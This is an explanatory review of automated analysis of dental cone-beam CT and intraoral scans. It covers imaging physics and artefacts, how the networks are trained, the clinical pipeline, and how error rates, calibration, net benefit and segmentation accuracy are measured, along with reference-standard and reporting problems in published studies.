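# Automated analysis of dental cone-beam CT and intraoral scans: accuracy, failure modes and clinician oversight

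## Dental images, three-dimensional scans and the software that reads them

Automated dental image analysis uses computer programs to outline teeth and jaws, flag signs of disease and help plan treatment. Most current programs rely on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values that engineers tune on example images. The programs work on ordinary dental X-rays (two-dimensional radiographs) and on two types of three-dimensional record. In cone-beam CT (CBCT), a cone-shaped X-ray beam turns around the head and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image of the teeth and jaws. An intraoral scan is a surface model of the teeth and gums that the dentist captures with an optical wand, without X-rays.

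### Two-dimensional radiographs

To take a radiograph, the dentist places a sensor on one side of the teeth and an X-ray source on the other. Enamel, bone and metal absorb more of the beam than gum or air does, so the sensor records a shadow picture in which they look white. A bitewing shows the crowns of the back teeth, a periapical radiograph shows a whole tooth with its root tip, and a panoramic radiograph shows both jaws. Pictures from a sensor inside the mouth are very sharp. In *Digital Dental Radiology and Diagnostics*, Oliveira (2025) considers them excellent for finding decay, bone loss around the teeth and disease at the root tip.

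The weakness of two-dimensional radiographs is that everything along the beam's path lands on the same spot. Kaasalainen, Ekholm and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dental cone beam CT* that the beam usually runs from the outside of the jaw towards the tongue. Structures that lie behind one another in that direction therefore overlap, and the dentist has to estimate their depth. A periapical lesion, which is bone loss at a root tip, usually from infection, appears as a dark area that can be hidden by the dense outer plate of the jawbone or the shadow of the sinus above the upper back teeth. Root canals overlap too. In *Clinical Benefits and Limitations of Cone-Beam Computed Tomography in Endodontic Practice*, Wong, Zhang and Lee (2025) cite a comparison in which periapical radiographs revealed a commonly missed extra canal in 8% of upper molars, while CBCT revealed it in 62%.

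A panoramic machine swings its source and sensor around the head and keeps only a narrow curved layer in focus. Anything outside that layer blurs, and some structures leave a second "ghost" image elsewhere in the picture. *An Overview of Cone-Beam Computed Tomography and Dental Panoramic Radiography in Dentistry* reproduces a radiograph with a dark patch near the front teeth that looks like a cyst or a tumour but is an artefact caused by the spine's shadow combined with the narrow focus.

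### Cone-beam CT

In a CBCT scanner, the X-ray source and a flat detector face each other across the patient's head and turn around it together. A scan takes 5 to 40 seconds and records 150 to more than 600 separate X-ray pictures, or projections, according to Pahadia, Katkar and Geha (2023) in *Effect of a Motion Artifact Correction System on Cone-Beam Computed Tomography*. Each projection is a flat image in which structures overlap, as in any other radiograph.

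The computer then works backwards from the shadows to the object. Along each straight line from the source to a point on the detector, tissue weakens the beam according to the Beer–Lambert law:

I = I₀ · exp(−∫ μ ds)

Here I₀ is the intensity that leaves the source, I is the intensity that arrives, and μ is how strongly the material at each point on the line weakens X-rays. Therefore −ln(I/I₀) gives the sum of μ along the line. A single sum doesn't show where on the line the dense material lies, but hundreds of sums from different directions narrow it down. Most scanners use a version of the 1984 Feldkamp algorithm. It filters each projection to sharpen the edges, then spreads every value back along the line it came from, a step called back-projection. The values add up where many lines through a dense root cross and largely cancel elsewhere.

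A cone-beam CT scan produces a block of voxels, small cubes that each carry one grey value. *Cone beam computed tomography in implant dentistry* (Jacobs, Salmon and colleagues, 2018) gives voxel widths of 0.08 to 0.4 mm. Because voxels are cubes, the dentist can view slices in any direction with similar sharpness. The operator also sets the field of view, the part of the head that the scan covers, which ranges from a few teeth to the whole face, and smaller fields allow finer detail.

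CBCT shows bone and teeth well but soft tissue poorly. Unlike medical CT, it has no standardised density scale (Hounsfield units). Jacobs and colleagues explain that its grey values vary with the machine, its settings and the patient's position. This variation is a bigger problem for a neural network, which computes with the grey values themselves, than for a dentist who looks mainly at shapes.

The other drawback is radiation. The table gives average effective doses, which account for how sensitive the exposed organs are, in microsieverts (µSv).

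| Image | Wong and colleagues | Oliveira (adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiograph with a sensor in the mouth | 1.32 | – |
| Panoramic radiograph | 17.94 | – |
| CBCT, small field of view | 96.5 | 84 |
| CBCT, medium field of view | 113.7 | 177 |
| CBCT, large field of view | 151.4 | 212 |

Doses vary widely around these averages. Oliveira reports adult doses from 5 to 652 µSv for small fields alone. For comparison, Wong and colleagues list 80 µSv for a transatlantic flight. Smaller voxels generally need more radiation for the same image noise, so the sharpest possible scan is rarely the right choice. Oliveira advises CBCT only where a lower-dose image is not enough to answer the question.

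### Why metal and movement spoil a CBCT scan

The reconstruction makes simplifying assumptions, several of which fail when a patient has a lot of dental work. The beam contains X-rays of different energies, but the reconstruction assumes they are all the same. A metal crown or implant filters out the lower-energy rays first, so the rays that get through are more penetrating on average. The computer therefore underestimates the density along their path, and dark bands appear beside the metal. This is called beam hardening. Behind thick metal, almost no lower-energy rays reach the detector, which is called photon starvation. Other rays bounce off the metal and strike the detector in the wrong place, and this scatter adds streaks. The limited number of projections also produces thin white lines around the metal. Even metal outside the field of view can degrade the image, because the beam crosses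 it on the way to the detector.

These flaws are normal in dental CBCT. Wong and colleagues cite a study of scans for root canal treatment that found scatter in every image and beam hardening in 94.7% of them, and they warn that such artefacts can be mistaken for root fractures or decay. The problem is worst in root-filled teeth, meaning those that have had root canal treatment, because they contain dense filling material right next to the bone suspected of disease. These are often the teeth that most need an accurate diagnosis.

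Back-projection also assumes that the patient keeps still. If the head shifts during the scan, the computer spreads the later projections back along the wrong lines, and edges blur or double. Pahadia and colleagues cite research in which patients moved by at least 0.5 mm in nearly 80% of examinations. The study of root canal scans found motion artefacts in only 7% of images, probably because small movements blur an image slightly without leaving an obvious flaw. A scan with 0.1 mm voxels does not show 0.1 mm detail in a living patient, because motion blurs clinical scans by about 0.5 mm, according to an estimate by Kaasalainen and colleagues. The pulse alone accounts for 0.08 to 0.09 mm.

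Correction software has mixed results. Pahadia and colleagues tried one manufacturer's motion correction on a test object with metal and plastic inserts. When the object was still, the correction roughly halved the contrast-to-noise ratio for aluminium, from 59.5 to 30.2. But in a cadaver study they discuss, correcting scans made with deliberate movement helped readers diagnose root-tip disease. Neural networks can also clean up scans, but their effect on diagnosis is often untested. In *Artificial Intelligence for Artifact Reduction in Cone Beam Computed Tomographic Images*, Soltani, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2025) reviewed 27 studies of these methods, covering all parts of the body, and found that most had not checked it.

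### Intraoral scans

An intraoral scanner is a handheld camera that usually projects light onto the teeth. *Intraoral Scanner Technologies* (Richert, Goujat and colleagues, 2017) describes how the scanner's software turns pictures into a model. The software picks out recognisable points, reads two coordinates of each from the picture and calculates the third, the distance. One way to calculate the distance is triangulation, which locates a point where the lines of sight from two viewpoints with known positions and angles cross. The software then matches points in overlapping pictures, joins the pieces and connects the points into a mesh of small triangles. The usual file format, STL, describes each triangle by its three corners and the direction it faces.

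The mesh from an intraoral scan records only surfaces, so it does not show roots or bone. According to Baradee and Spies (2025), in *Are Conventional Impressions Obsolete?*, a scanner accurately captures only surfaces that are visible and dry. A scan can document a receding gum line, but it does not measure the depth of a gum pocket or the loss of the tooth's attachment, so *Diagnostic and Therapeutic Approaches in Periodontology* does not accept it as a replacement for the dentist's probe.

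Surface scans also contain errors. Each picture covers a small area, and small mismatches accumulate as the software joins pictures along a whole dental arch. Saliva, blood or the tongue can become part of the model. Where gum lies close against a tooth prepared for a crown, the software may bridge the gap and hide the edge that the crown has to meet. These errors can be hard to see on screen because, as Richert and colleagues note, shading and smoothing make a mesh look more accurate than it is.

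Some treatments need both a CBCT volume and an intraoral scan. For guided implant surgery, the clinic in *Radiographic Imaging Use Across Stages of Implant-Supported Rehabilitation* merges the two so that the plan shows the bone and the visible surface together. If they are poorly aligned, the plan shifts relative to the patient.

### Training a network on labelled images

To build a program that outlines teeth in CBCT, engineers collect scans in which experts have marked the teeth voxel by voxel. A neural network takes in the grey values and outputs, for every voxel, the probability that it belongs to a tooth. At first the network's adjustable values are more or less arbitrary, and so is its output. The training procedure calculates the mismatch between the output and the experts' labels as a single number, the loss. It then works out which small change to each value would reduce the loss,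 makes those changes, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Engineers then test the network on scans that were not used in training, because a network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new patients.

The network learns whatever patterns connect the images with the labels, including the labellers' mistakes, rather than following written rules for what a tooth or a lesion looks like. If the labellers overlooked faint lesions, training rewards the network for overlooking them too. In *Smarter Radiographs*, an article for American root canal specialists, Dianat (2026) writes that a system not trained on internal resorption, for example, in which a root dissolves from the inside, will not identify it. Dianat adds that most published studies use small datasets from a single centre, with labels of very uneven quality.

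A network's output takes the same form as the labels it was trained on. In classification, the network assigns a category, such as "root-filled", to a whole image or tooth. In detection, it determines whether and where a finding is present, and typically marks the location with a box or highlight. In segmentation, it assigns each voxel or mesh triangle to a structure, such as a single tooth, the jawbone or a nerve canal, so that volumes and distances can be measured. Voxels and mesh triangles require different network designs because only voxels sit on a regular grid.

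### One patient, from scan to decision

A hypothetical patient has a dull ache around a lower right molar with an old root filling and a metal crown. A periapical radiograph shows nothing definite, so the dentist orders a CBCT scan. The first errors can occur during this scan, since the field of view may miss the source of the pain, the crown causes streaks across the root in the image, and the patient may move.

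The practice uploads the scan to a cloud service such as Diagnocat, a commercial platform that many dental studies have tested. A mix-up of files would attach the results to the wrong patient. The service may also receive only the image. In *AI-Based Detection of Dental Features on CBCT*, Diagnocat processed scans without the patient's symptoms, history or any other clinical data.

Next the program locates each tooth and numbers it. In the common FDI system, the first digit stands for the quarter of the mouth and the second for the tooth's position counted from the midline, so the aching molar is tooth 46. If a neighbouring tooth is missing and the others have drifted into the gap, the program can misnumber them and record a correct finding under the wrong tooth. It can also overlook a tooth. In *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings*,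 the software overlooked some of the root-filled teeth, and the investigators left them out of the analysis. In a dental practice, the program gives no warning when it overlooks a tooth, and a hurried reader could assume that the tooth is healthy.

The program then segments the image, outlining the tooth and the structures around it. A streak from the crown may shift the outline away from the true edge of the root, and any measurement based on the outline will include that error.

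Further networks then compute a probability for each possible finding. *Clinically applicable artificial intelligence system for dental diagnosis with CBCT* describes how an operating threshold, fixed in advance, turns these scores into a yes or no. *The detection of apical radiolucencies in periapical radiographs* reports that, on such radiographs, Diagnocat highlights lesions with a probability above 50% by default and above 30% in an optional setting. If the same thresholds applied to our patient's scan and tooth 46 scored 42%, the report would show a lesion only with the optional setting. A lower threshold catches more real lesions but also raises more false alarms. A score of 42% does not necessarily mean that 42 of 100 such teeth are affected.

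The dentist sees the results on screen as a chart or report, often with little indication of how the software produced them. *Accuracy of artificial intelligence-based detection of dental crowding and spacing* evaluated Diagnocat's detection of crowded and widely spaced teeth, but could test only the final categories because the investigators could not export contact points or editable outlines. Programs that write prose can also introduce errors in the text. The sample reports in *EviDent-CBCT* (2026), a research project on drafting text from CBCT scans, include details that do not match the reference report.

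The dentist then has to combine the report with the scan, the patient's account and an examination of the tooth. At this last step, the dentist can accept a false finding, dismiss a true one, or look only at the areas the program has highlighted.

### What the software is for, and what an error costs

In diagnosis, a false positive can lead a dentist to drill or root-treat a healthy tooth, which permanently alters it, while a missed lesion can leave an untreated infection to spread through the bone.

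In root canal treatment, the dentist uses the images to find all the canals before cleaning and sealing them. A missed canal can keep the infection going, and Wong and colleagues report that missed anatomy accounts for up to 82.6% of failures with disease at the root tip. An outline that puts a narrowed canal in the wrong place could guide the drill through the side of the root.

A single wrong outline is probably most dangerous in implant planning. A canal in the lower jaw holds the nerve that gives feeling to the lower lip and chin, and drilling an implant into it can cause lasting numbness or pain. Jacobs and colleagues show a jaw in which the nerve leaves the bone through two openings instead of the usual one, a variation that puts the nerve at risk if the planner overlooks it. They also report that distances measured on CBCT can be accurate to 0.2 mm but are sometimes off by 1 mm, before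 any software error is added.

Crown-design software works from the mesh. The pipeline in *From Full and Partial Intraoral Scans to Crown Proposal* (2026) produces a preliminary crown in about three minutes and leaves the dentist to cut the margin line and check the contacts with neighbouring teeth. The margin matters because gaps of more than 0.12 mm between crown and tooth may cause lesions and make the crown fail, according to *Does Intraoral Scanning at the Subgingival Finish Line Affect the Accuracy*. Aligners, the removable plastic trays that straighten teeth, also start from a mesh, which the software has divided into single teeth. A misplaced boundary can produce a tray that fits badly or presses on the wrong spot. Unless the orthodontist adds X-ray images, the plan shows the crowns of the teeth but not their roots, so teeth that look well aligned on the screen may have a root pressed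 against thin bone.

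## How error rates are measured

To measure how often a program is wrong, investigators run it on images for which they already have an answer, the reference standard, and count the disagreements. For a yes-or-no finding such as a periapical lesion, every tooth falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is an affected tooth that the program flags, and a false negative (FN) is an affected tooth that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a healthy tooth with a flag, and a true negative (TN) is a healthy tooth without one. The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

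- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of affected teeth that the program flags
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy teeth that it leaves unflagged
- Positive predictive value = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged teeth that are affected
- Negative predictive value = TN / (TN + FN), the share of unflagged teeth that are healthy

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true state of the tooth. A dentist reading a report knows what the program flagged but not the tooth's true state, so the predictive values are closer to what the dentist needs. Many papers also give overall accuracy, (TP + TN) / n, where n is the number of teeth. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to rare findings because, if 5% of teeth are affected, a program that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

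### The same program at two levels of prevalence

Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of teeth that are affected. Büttner, Rokhshad and colleagues, in *Core outcomes measures in dental computer vision studies (DentalCOMS)*, give the relation:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Artificial intelligence for detecting periapical radiolucencies* (Pul and Schwendicke, 2024) reports that two pooled analyses, each of more than 300,000 teeth, found periapical lesions in 5% and 6.4% of teeth. At 5%, 50 of every 1,000 teeth have a lesion and 950 do not. Suppose, using figures from published tests on CBCT scans, that program A has a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 65.2%, and program B has a sensitivity of 61.2% and a specificity of 95.0%.

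Program A finds about 47 of the 50 lesions (0.939 × 50) but also flags about 331 of the 950 healthy teeth (0.348 × 950). Its positive predictive value, the share of its 378 flags that are correct, is therefore about 12%. Program B finds only 31 lesions but flags 48 healthy teeth, so its positive predictive value is about 39%. The table repeats the calculation for a group in which 72% of teeth have a lesion, the prevalence among the root-filled teeth in *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings*.

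| Per 1,000 teeth | A, 5% affected | B, 5% affected | A, 72% affected | B, 72% affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions found | 47 | 31 | 676 | 441 |
| Lesions missed | 3 | 19 | 44 | 279 |
| Healthy teeth flagged | 331 | 48 | 97 | 14 |
| Healthy teeth left unflagged | 619 | 902 | 183 | 266 |
| Positive predictive value | 12% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| Negative predictive value | 99.5% | 98% | 81% | 49% |

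At 72% prevalence, almost every tooth that program B flags has a lesion, but so do about half of the teeth it leaves unflagged. The absence of a flag is therefore almost no use for ruling out a lesion in this group, although it is reassuring in the low-prevalence group.

Prevalence also varies between teeth in the same mouth. *Diagnostic Performance* cites pooled estimates of 39% for root-filled teeth and 3% for untreated ones. With program B's error rates, a flag would be right about 89% of the time on a root-filled tooth and about 27% of the time on an untreated one.

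These calculations assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group of patients to another, but they often do not. Sensitivity is an average over the lesions in the sample. The software that supplied program B's figures found 33.6% of lesions under 1 mm and 81.4% of those between 1 and 3 mm, so a practice that sees mostly early disease should expect a sensitivity below 61.2%. Specificity can also change, for instance if more of the healthy teeth have crowns that cause streaks across the image. Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues (2026), in *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, cite a review of radiology algorithms in which 70 of 86 performed worse on external data. The 5% columns in the table therefore do not forecast results for any particular practice.

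### Thresholds and the ROC curve

A program's sensitivity and specificity depend on its operating threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) condenses it into one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen affected tooth gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half:

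AUC = P(affected score > healthy score) + ½ · P(scores equal)

An AUC of 1 means that every affected tooth scores higher than every healthy tooth, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Since the AUC depends only on the ranking of the scores, it can be high even when the program performs badly at the threshold dentists use. In *Diagnostic Performance*, the AUC for missed root canals was 0.984, but the software flagged 69.6% of them at the manufacturer's threshold of 0.50. Lowering the threshold to 0.09 would have raised this to 97.5% and reduced specificity from 99.6% to 88.5%.

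The investigators chose 0.09 because it maximised Youden's index, J = sensitivity + specificity − 1, which rose from 0.69 to 0.86. Youden's index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. At 5% prevalence, however, one point of sensitivity represents 0.5 teeth per 1,000 and one point of specificity represents 9.5. Whether trading one for the other is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm, which the index does not take into account. For rare findings, many researchers add a precision–recall curve, which plots the positive predictive value ("precision") against sensitivity ("recall") and so shows when false alarms are numerous.

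### Calibration

The score of 42% for tooth 46 means a 42% chance of a lesion only if the program is well calibrated, so that about 42% of all teeth with such scores have one. A program can rank teeth well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every score from a well-calibrated program would leave the AUC unchanged, because the AUC depends only on the ranking, but the scores would then understate the chance of a lesion.

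The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for an affected tooth and 0 for a healthy one:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The Brier score mixes calibration with ranking, so analysts often add a recalibration model, which looks for the straight line that best turns the program's scores into observed risks on a log-odds scale:

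log-odds(lesion) = a + b · log-odds(score)

Perfect calibration gives an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. For lesions at the root tip, *Diagnostic Performance* reports an intercept of +1.78. At a score of 50%, where the log-odds are zero, this corresponds to an actual risk of about 86%. Among teeth with scores around 0.5%, 45% had a lesion. The Brier score was 0.266. Giving every tooth a score of 72%, the prevalence in the sample, would have produced a better Brier score, about 0.20, so as probabilities the software's scores were worse than using no image analysis. They still ranked teeth fairly well, with an AUC of 0.864.

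Part of the miscalibration may come from the unusual sample, in which 72% of teeth are diseased. A program tuned on ordinary patients would tend to give scores that are too low in such a sample, and could give scores that are too high in a practice with few lesions.

### Net benefit

None of these measures includes the cost of a mistake. Net benefit does, by means of a threshold probability p, the risk of disease at which the dentist would consider it worth acting:

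Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × p/(1 − p)

The factor p/(1 − p) sets how much each false alarm counts against each lesion found. If a dentist is willing to re-examine five teeth to find one lesion, p is 0.20 and the factor is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel one lesion found. At 5% prevalence, program A has a net benefit of 47 − 331 × 0.25 ≈ −36 per 1,000 teeth, which is worse than the zero net benefit of flagging nothing. Program B has a net benefit of about +19, and flagging every tooth has one of −188.

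At 72% prevalence, the order reverses. Program A reaches about 652 per 1,000, compared with 650 for flagging every tooth and only 437 for program B. When disease is this common, a dentist who closely examines every root-filled tooth does better than one who examines only those that program B flags.

A decision curve repeats the calculation over a range of values of p. Normally the analyst also sets the program's own threshold to each value of p, so poorly calibrated scores reduce the net benefit. *Diagnostic Performance* used values of p from 0.05 to 0.50. For missed canals and for root fillings that were too short or too long, the software had a higher net benefit than either flagging everything or flagging nothing. For lesions at the root tip, flagging every tooth was better over most of the range. The study used only anonymised scans, without symptoms or treatment results, and counted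 a flag as a reason for a second look, so its curves don't show whether patients would be better off.

### Teeth, patients and confidence intervals

A specificity of 95% applies to one finding on one tooth, so a patient with 28 healthy teeth gives the program 28 chances to raise a false alarm. On average, such a patient would get 1.4 false flags. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Even at 99% specificity, it would be about 25%. A program that checks for several findings at once has more chances to raise a false alarm.

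The errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, if a patient moves during the scan, all the teeth blur. The average stays at 1.4 false flags per patient, but they are concentrated in fewer patients, so the share with at least one is below 76%.

Papers variously count teeth, tooth surfaces, lesions, images or patients, and percentages for different units aren't interchangeable. Büttner and colleagues, who surveyed 26 experts in two rounds, recommend reporting root-tip lesions per tooth and decay per tooth and per surface. They also point out that specificity is undefined for programs that draw boxes around findings, because an image can hold any number of boxes and the number of correctly undrawn ones therefore has no limit. Specificity can be calculated only after the investigators fix the number of possible findings, for example one per tooth. Segmentation programs label every pixel,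 so correct negatives can be counted, but they can inflate accuracy. If a lesion fills 1% of an image, a blank output labels 99% of the pixels correctly.

Clustering of errors within patients also makes a result less precise. Teeth from one patient share a scanner, an exposure and a set of metal fillings, so 28 teeth from one mouth provide less information than 28 teeth from 28 mouths. A common approximation divides the number of teeth by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of teeth per patient and ρ is the correlation between them. With 28 teeth per patient and a correlation of only 0.1, 1,000 teeth provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. An analysis that ignores this correlation gives too narrow a confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data).

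The cluster bootstrap is one remedy. *Diagnostic Performance* covered 358 teeth in 167 scans. The computer drew 167 scans at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. It included every tooth from each scan drawn, recalculated the sensitivity, and repeated the procedure 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gave an interval of 54.9% to 67.5% around the sensitivity of 61.2% for root-tip lesions. Treating the 258 affected teeth as independent would have given about 55.3% to 67.1%. The difference is small because half of the scans contained only one root-filled tooth. It would probably be larger in a study of whole mouths.

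All 167 scans came from one machine in one German practice. Resampling cannot correct for an unrepresentative sample, so the interval does not apply to other practices.

### Scoring an outline

For segmentation, the standard measure is the Dice score. If A is the set of voxels in the program's outline and B the set in the reference outline, then

Dice = 2 · |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score is 1 for identical outlines and 0 for outlines that don't overlap. It is the same as the F1 score that detection studies report, which is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Some papers instead give intersection over union, the shared area divided by the combined area. This is lower than Dice except at 0 and 1, where the two are equal. For example, a Dice score of 0.58 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.41.

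Dice scores depend heavily on the size of the structure. If a circle 3 mm across, roughly the width of a nerve canal, is shifted by 1 mm, its Dice score against the original is about 0.58. For a circle 10 mm across, closer to the width of a molar, the same shift gives a score of 0.87. The scores for spheres of these sizes are about 0.52 and 0.85. The error is 1 mm in each case, and that distance is what matters to a clinician drilling towards the nerve. Comparing a Dice score for canals with one for teeth or jaws is therefore close to meaningless.

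Surface distances avoid this problem. For each point on one outline, the computer finds the nearest point on the other, then repeats this in the opposite direction. The average of these distances is the average surface distance, and the largest is the Hausdorff distance. For both pairs of circles, the average is about 0.6 mm and the largest is 1 mm. A single stray voxel can make the Hausdorff distance very large, so many studies report the 95th percentile instead, which excludes the largest 5% of distances. This is sensible for comparing programs, but the excluded points may include the place where an implant would hit the nerve.

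Any of these measures can hide a local failure when averaged over a large structure. Leaving the last millimetre of a root out of the segmentation hardly changes the Dice score for the whole tooth, but dentists need the root tip to check for infection and measure the length of the canal.

Outlining a lesion well is also different from diagnosing it correctly. Pul and Schwendicke list a study in which a program found most of the lesions on CBCT, with a sensitivity of 93%, but outlined them poorly, with a Dice score of only 0.67. The test set had only four scans. The result also depends on how much overlap counts as a detection. The threshold is often 50%, and Büttner and colleagues warn that the developers choose it themselves.

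### What counts as the truth

The measures described so far all treat the reference standard as correct. In most dental studies, that standard is the opinion of dentists looking at the same images that the program analysed. Of the 24 studies of root-tip lesions that Pul and Schwendicke reviewed, 21 took their labels from the same type of image that the program was tested on. Five relied on a single dentist, and in six it was unclear who had done the labelling or how many people had been involved.

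Comparing a program's findings with those of dentists measures its agreement with the dentists, as Kachmar and colleagues emphasise, and not how accurately it detects disease. This can make a program look worse or better than it is. Suppose 50 of 1,000 teeth have a lesion and the experts overlook ten of them. If a perfect program flags all 50, the investigators count ten of its correct flags as false positives. A program that overlooks the same ten lesions gets a perfect score, although its true sensitivity is 80%. The second case is a real danger because networks learn from labels that experts make in the same way.

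Using several experts reduces careless mistakes and individual quirks. In *Diagnostic Performance*, two dentists with six and ten years of experience independently graded each tooth, and a professor of endodontics (root canal treatment) settled the 11 disagreements. The dentists agreed on at least 98.8% of teeth for every finding. They could still have made the same errors, because they looked at the same scans, with the same streaks and voxel size. Very small lesions tend not to show up on CBCT, since a voxel at the edge of a lesion averages bone and gap into one grey value. The 33.6% figure for lesions under 1 mm covers only those the dentists could see.

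For two-dimensional radiographs, a CBCT scan of the same tooth is a stronger reference because it removes the overlap between structures. Only one of the 24 studies used it this way. But dentists do not order CBCT for everyone, so patients who have both images tend to be the difficult or suspicious cases. A lesion can also grow or heal if the two images are taken far apart in time. CBCT will also show some lesions that are not visible on the radiograph. Counting these as errors makes sense when measuring how much disease the radiograph misses, but not when measuring how well the program reads the image.

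Micro-CT is a laboratory form of CT with voxels of a few hundredths of a millimetre or less. It can show the true course of a narrow root canal and is a good reference for outlines. It is used on extracted teeth or small pieces of jaw. A program may be more accurate on scans of these specimens than on scans of patients, because the specimens don't move and usually have no neighbouring crowns to cause streaks. Extracted teeth are also a biased sample, because dentists usually had a reason to remove them.

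Histology, the examination of tissue under a microscope, is the most direct way to identify disease. It can reveal inflammation before enough bone is lost to show on any X-ray. But dentists obtain tissue only when they operate or extract a tooth, so the samples contain mostly severe and persistent cases and almost no healthy teeth. This can inflate estimates of sensitivity and make specificity impossible to estimate. One of the 24 studies supported its image readings with histology and clinical tests. Similarly, for gum disease, *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a 2026 review, found that nearly all studies used human readings as the reference and that none used CBCT, surgery or histology.

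Experts' outlines have the same weakness. If two experts' outlines of the same canal overlap with a Dice score of 0.85, a program that scores 0.88 against one of those outlines is not necessarily more accurate than one that scores 0.85.

### Easy cases, missing cases and tuned thresholds

Even with a perfect reference standard, investigators can make a program look more accurate than it is by their choice of cases. The crudest way is to test it on obvious lesions and clearly healthy teeth, leaving out the doubtful cases. Pul and Schwendicke found that many studies didn't adequately describe how they chose their positive and negative images, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

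The bone-loss review found that studies commonly excluded blurred, distorted or heavily restored images, which left a set that was easier to read than those seen in everyday practice. If a program was tested only on teeth without crowns, for example, its error rate on crowned teeth is unknown. Kachmar and colleagues say it can be reasonable to exclude scans that a dentist would also refuse to read, provided that the manufacturer limits the program's intended use accordingly.

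Software sometimes excludes hard cases from the analysis by overlooking the teeth altogether. In *Diagnostic Performance*, it overlooked 25 of 383 teeth, and these had more than their share of important findings. With those teeth added back and every finding on them counted as undetected, sensitivity for missed canals fell from 69.6% to 64.7%. The lower figure is closer to what a dentist would experience.

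Tuning a threshold on the test data also makes accuracy look better than it is. The threshold of 0.09 for missed canals was the best one for those 358 teeth, but some of its advantage is due to chance and won't carry over to new patients. The investigators call it a candidate for future testing, not a validated setting. In a sound study, researchers choose the threshold on one set of patients, then measure performance on another without changing it. The bone-loss review found several studies that did not state whether the threshold was chosen before or after looking at the test results.

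Test patients can also leak into the training data. A CBCT volume contains hundreds of slices, and neighbouring slices are nearly identical. If engineers split the slices at random, almost every test image will have a near-duplicate in the training data. Splitting by patient prevents this but, as Kachmar and colleagues note, does not account for the clustering of teeth within the test set, which requires a method such as the bootstrap.

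### Standards, checklists and how studies comply

The first US standard on AI in dentistry, the American Dental Association's *ANSI/ADA Standard No. 1110-1* (2025), specifies which annotations and other information should accompany two-dimensional radiographs used to test image-analysis software. A draft circulated for comment (American Dental Association, 2024) gives more detail, although the final text may differ. The draft calls for images with as little processing as possible, lossless compression and a common tooth-numbering system. It also requires each image to carry data such as the equipment manufacturer, the institution and the date, so that users can trace it to its source.

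For label quality, the draft lists agreement between annotators, intersection over union, sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values, but gives a number for only one measure, an F1 score of 0.7. A fixed F1 score is hard to interpret without the prevalence, because Program B from the example would score about 0.48 at 5% prevalence and 0.75 at 72%. The quality criteria include no minimum number of images and no rule for establishing the true diagnosis.

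A companion technical report on diagnosis proposes an independent test set, according to the American Dental Association's *Artificial Intelligence in Dentistry*. The set would contain known diagnoses from validated sources and be held by a third party that does not make AI products. Users, developers and approval agencies could then compare programs on the same images. An international standard published in April 2025 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for training, validation and test data. All three documents cover two-dimensional radiographs, not CBCT volumes or intraoral scans.

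Several checklists set out what a study should report. STARD-AI, a 2025 extension of the main checklist for diagnostic accuracy studies, covers where the data came from and how researchers divided it, which version of the program they tested, and how they turned its output into a decision. CLAIM, a 44-item checklist for medical imaging AI, goes into more detail on how the developers built and trained the model. *Artificial intelligence in dental research* (Schwendicke, Singh and colleagues, 2021) provides a 31-item checklist for dentistry, which includes the source and training of the annotators. Büttner and colleagues recommend that every dental image study report eight measures, after an earlier review counted 42 different ones in use. The eight, which do not include calibration or net benefit, are the set of four counts (true and false positives and negatives), accuracy, sensitivity, specificity,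 positive predictive value, the F1 score and the areas under the ROC and precision–recall curves.

Published studies often report accuracy incompletely. *Machine learning in dentistry* (Lakhotia, Godrej and colleagues, 2025) checked 280 studies from 2018 to 2023 and found that 86% reported how well the model separated cases, such as an AUC, but only 20% reported calibration. About 95% were purely retrospective. In Pul and Schwendicke's review, only four of 24 studies gave all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives), so the pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 96% are based on those four. Incomplete reporting predates the current wave of AI. *Adequate Reporting of Dental Diagnostic Accuracy Studies is Lacking* (2019) compared papers from eight dental journals with the original STARD checklist and found their reporting inadequate.

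A study with a weak design can still score well on a reporting checklist, because the checklist covers how completely a paper describes its methods, not how good they are. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a 2026 review of software for detecting disease around implants, found that studies fulfilled 67.5% to 82.5% of the applicable items on the CLAIM checklist, but none had tested its program on external data. CLAIM's developers never intended it to be used as a score.

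Reviewers use separate tools, mainly the QUADAS series, to judge whether a study's design could have distorted its result. Their ratings vary a lot. One review of decay detection on bitewings rated all 23 of its studies at high risk of bias in at least one respect, according to *From remote screening to precision prevention*. Kachmar and colleagues cite another review, on images taken inside the mouth, that used a modified QUADAS tool and rated 19 of 23 studies at low risk. The two reviews may have covered different papers, so the gap could reflect better studies, a more lenient tool or both. Outsiders can seldom settle such questions by recalculating the results, because only 12% of the studies that Lakhotia and colleagues checked had public data.

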